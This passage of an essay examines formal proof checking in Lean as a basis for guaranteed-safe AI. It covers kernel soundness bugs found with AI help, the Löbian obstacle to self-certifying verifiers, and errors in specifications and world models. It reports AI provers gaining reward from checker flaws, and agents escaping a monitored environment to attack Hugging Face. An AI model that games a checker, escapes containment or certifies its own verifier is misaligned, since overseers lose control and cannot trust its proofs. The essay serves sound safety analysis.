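Inaccessible cardinals are one kind of large cardinal. Lean's logic needs more of them as a proof uses more levels of types, but any one proof uses only finitely many levels. Harrison also proved, with no extra axiom, that higher-order logic minus its axiom of infinity is consistent. A logic can prove the consistency of a weaker one, as in the chain of successors.

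Carneiro's consistency proof for the earlier version of Lean no longer applies directly, because Lean 4 added new kinds of data types and a new rule for when two records are equal. The Lean4Lean checker can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. The verification of Lean4Lean itself is unfinished, and Carneiro calls the treatment of data types a known gap, but the work has uncovered one bug in the official kernel.

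By the second incompleteness theorem, Lean could prove its own consistency only if it were inconsistent. The assumptions in the table are a better basis for trust, since set theorists have worked with inaccessible cardinals for about a century without finding a contradiction.

### Faulty programs

The bugs that people have found are nearly all in the programs. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a report on a large collaboration in algebra, defines a *soundness bug* as a bug in the kernel that makes false statements provable. Somebody who exploits one gets a certified proof of False, from which everything else follows. ("Soundness" is here a property of a program, not of the theory T.)

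Carneiro reports that nobody found a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its whole release history. Lean 4's kernel gained features for speed, and these introduced some bugs. Other checkers have had such bugs too. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions several in Isabelle, and Carneiro refers to a list that Rocq's developers keep.

In the summer of 2026, AI systems began to find these bugs much faster. On 22 July, Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 to fix a bug that let a malicious program prove False. Lean (2026) credits the discovery to Patrick Hulin, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The damage was limited because the program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already cheat in simpler ways. The bug did not affect Comparator, the tool that Lean recommends for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

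Three days later Ramana Kumar, who had worked with Fallenstein on reflection in HOL4, published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if we keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n by 3n + 1, we always reach 1. Kumar had produced the disproof with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust.

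On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, the developers had a fix within an hour. The kernel had failed to check some arguments in declarations of data types. Nanoda did check them, but it had a different bug, which its developer had fixed a week earlier, so both accepted the disproof. The new version of Lean came out the same day. According to Lean's notes, this bug could also deceive users of comparator.

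Lean's notes for version 4.33.0, of 10 August, list twelve changes that fix or strengthen the checking of proofs. Five of them fixed soundness problems, including the two from July, and two of these five problems could mislead users of comparator. Version 4.34.0, of 14 September, fixed three more flaws that allowed a proof of False. Two were in the kernel and one was in the software that manages memory while Lean runs. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who had used the company's internal models, reported all three.

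According to the notes for that version, the three bugs matter for proofs from an untrusted source, since nobody would trigger them by accident. This is reasonable reassurance for mathematicians, but a gate that accepts safety proofs written by a powerful AI system is checking proofs from an untrusted source. De Moura expects more problems of this kind. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, quotes him as saying that AIs "are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

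A flaw outside the kernel can also mislead people. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's editor marking a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct. The flaw was in a function that cuts pieces out of text. It affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers fixed it for 4.34.0.

### Why the difference matters

De Moura describes the Collatz bug as an error in the implementation, not in Lean's theory. This is reassuring for most users, because a genuine proof remains valid after the repair and they can recheck it with the new kernel. If the logic itself were inconsistent, rechecking would be pointless, because proofs of false statements would obey the rules too. The developers would have to change the rules, as Martin-Löf did after Girard's discovery, and people might have to rewrite correct proofs that relied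 on the old rules.

For somebody who relies on one certificate, the difference is smaller. Until it is repaired, a faulty kernel can certify an action as safe even though the action bursts the tank, just as a trivial logic can. Brossard points out that the strictest security certificates, such as those for some military systems, require formal proofs. If a company had used an affected version of Lean to get such a certificate, nobody should trust it until somebody had rechecked the proofs.

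The best protection so far is to check each proof with several independent kernels. Lean runs a public arena for such kernels, and a disagreement between two of them reveals a bug that using either alone would have missed. The three bugs of September show why two kernels may be too few. Nanoda rejected the false proofs based on the first bug but accepted the one based on the second, which Lean4Lean probably doesn't have. The third bug could not affect nanoda, which doesn't run on Lean's own software, but it might affect Lean4Lean, which is written in Lean. Copying code also weakens the protection. For example, Lean4Lean had the Collatz bug because its treatment of data types was a translation of the official kernel's.

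### AI provers that benefited from a flaw

AI companies train provers by rewarding them when a checker accepts their proofs, so a prover can learn to exploit a flaw in the checker. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) found in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 rested on such a flaw. One was for one of the 488 problems in miniF2F, and two, from a smaller version of the model, were for problems in PutnamBench. Lean's outer part had reported success although no finished theorem had passed the kernel. Lean's developers have since repaired the flaw.

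Three proofs are a small part of the model's results, and they don't show that it had learned to cheat in general. Ammanamanchi and colleagues still expect provers trained this way to find and exploit any loophole that increases their reward. They recommend using the strictest checks during training as well as in the final test.

*NanoProof* (2026) describes another case, in an interface that AI provers use to try single steps in Lean. The interface did not always pass the result to the kernel, so it accepted some incorrect proofs. It now checks the whole proof after every step, which stops the incorrect proofs but wrongly rejects some correct steps. NanoProof's developers therefore check every finished proof in Lean directly. This takes little extra work and would also have caught the three DeepSeek proofs, if it had included a test that the theorem had passed the kernel.

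### Guaranteed safe AI

In May 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and fourteen others published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which proposes basing AI safety on proofs like these. In this approach, a *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Where certainty isn't possible, the certificate may instead give an upper limit on the probability of harm. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for a programme with a similar approach.

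Kang and Kim explain why testing is no substitute for proof. A test covers one input for a limited time, while a safety claim covers every input and every number of steps. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so in principle one could test them all. But 300 bits already allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, and real computers have billions of bits.

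A proof covers all of them using an *invariant*, a property that holds at the start, remains true after every step, and rules out the accident. For the chemical plant, the invariant might be that the pressure is below 40 bar whenever the inlet valve is open and below 50 bar otherwise. The engineers have to show that no step of the controller breaks this invariant. It then follows by induction that the invariant holds throughout every run, so the proof never has to follow a complete run of the plant.

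Kang and Kim point out that the environment from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had no proof of this kind. It had a monitor and had passed OpenAI's tests, but the agents got out through a path that the monitor didn't cover. Kang and Kim recommend designing containment systems so that each is proved safe before anyone switches it on. They cite existing verified software as models, such as an operating-system kernel from 2009, and mention guaranteed safe AI only as a direction for further work.

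Safety proofs have advanced most for ordinary software. *who watches the watchers* reports that ten AI agents wrote a version of zlib, a widely used data compression program, and proved it correct in Lean without human help. Large language models remain harder because no one has a world model that covers everything such a model might do, and because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers instead of readable code.

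### Where Curry and Löb come in

Let T be the logic in which engineers prove Safe(C), where C is a fixed controller and Safe(C) now means that the pressure stays below the limit whatever inputs C receives. The proof is about C's code and the equations for the plant. Curry's paradox does not arise, provided T excludes types like Bad. Löb's theorem doesn't block the proof either, because Safe(C) does not mention provability and no step derives a sentence from the fact that T proves it. The engineers make that inference themselves when they read the theorem and switch on the plant. They rely on T being consistent, but they don't need T to prove its own consistency.

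Suppose C contains a gate that accepts any action with a proof of safety in T. To prove Safe(C), the engineers then need the soundness schema for T, which T can't prove in general. They can prove Safe(C) in a stronger logic, for instance one that assumes one more inaccessible cardinal. They have to do this only once, because C doesn't change and the engineers who use the stronger logic are outside C.

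The obstacle returns when the system has to do the engineers' part of the work. If C may replace its own gate and can use only T, it is in the same position as A1, which could not approve a successor that used A1's own proof system. A programme therefore avoids the Löbian obstacle if humans control the verifier and its updates, but not if an AI system can certify and install its own next verifier.

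Updates to the proof checker itself fall between these cases. Carneiro hopes that Lean4Lean will help justify future changes to Lean's kernel and logic. Lean could prove that a new kernel obeys the old rules. If the rules change, Lean might still prove "if the old logic is consistent, then so is the new one", which Gödel's theorem permits. People who already trust the old logic can then trust the new one. An agent that reasons only in the old logic can prove the same conditional, but it cannot prove that the old logic is consistent.

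### A correct proof of the wrong thing

Some critics of guaranteed safe AI accept the logic but object that a valid proof is worth little if the specification or the world model is wrong. Levine gives the example of a tool that produces a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. Kang and Kim distinguish definitions that fail to capture what people mean by safety from models that do not match the deployed system.

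Mistakes in formal statements are common even in mathematics, where the intended meaning is usually clear. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic tests on thirteen versions of five collections of Lean problems, about 10,000 problems in all. The tests raised 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases they could prove that something was wrong. Some statements were false, and others had assumptions that contradicted each other. (Many of the problems occur in several versions, so these numbers are not error rates.)

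Two of these mistakes would be disastrous in a safety specification. The first involves subtraction. Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 when both are natural numbers. Suppose engineers define the safety margin as the limit minus the pressure, both as natural numbers, and call an action safe if the margin is never below zero. With a limit of 50 bar and a pressure of 70 bar, the margin is 0, so the action counts as safe. Every other action also counts as safe, and an honest AI system using a perfect checker could prove that it meets the specification.

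The other mistake is a world model that contradicts itself. Suppose one assumption implies that valves A and B are never open together, and another implies that both are open during start-up. By explosion, the system can then prove that every action during start-up is safe. The logic is consistent and the kernel has no bugs, but the logic together with the world model is trivial, so the gate approves everything, as it did with the self-vouching system. Engineers can guard against both mistakes by checking that the system proves a few known dangerous actions *unsafe*, and by searching for a proof of 0 = 1 from the world model.

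Such tests don't reveal everything a specification leaves out. Somebody who attacked the verified version of zlib found two bugs, neither of which contradicted the proofs. One let an attacker make the program unusable, which the specification had not ruled out. The other was in the software that runs Lean programs, and the proofs had assumed that this software was correct.

World models are harder still. Andrew Dickson argued on LessWrong in 2024 that the AI risks people fear most involve things like biology, which nobody can model accurately enough for a proof. This is a strong objection to any promise to prove that an AI system will never cause a catastrophe. It is much weaker against a proof that a controller keeps a valve shut or that a program can't write to certain files, because the relevant part of the world is small and engineers have designed most of it. Even there, as Kang and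 Kim note, an attacker works on the real system and will look for places where it differs from the model.
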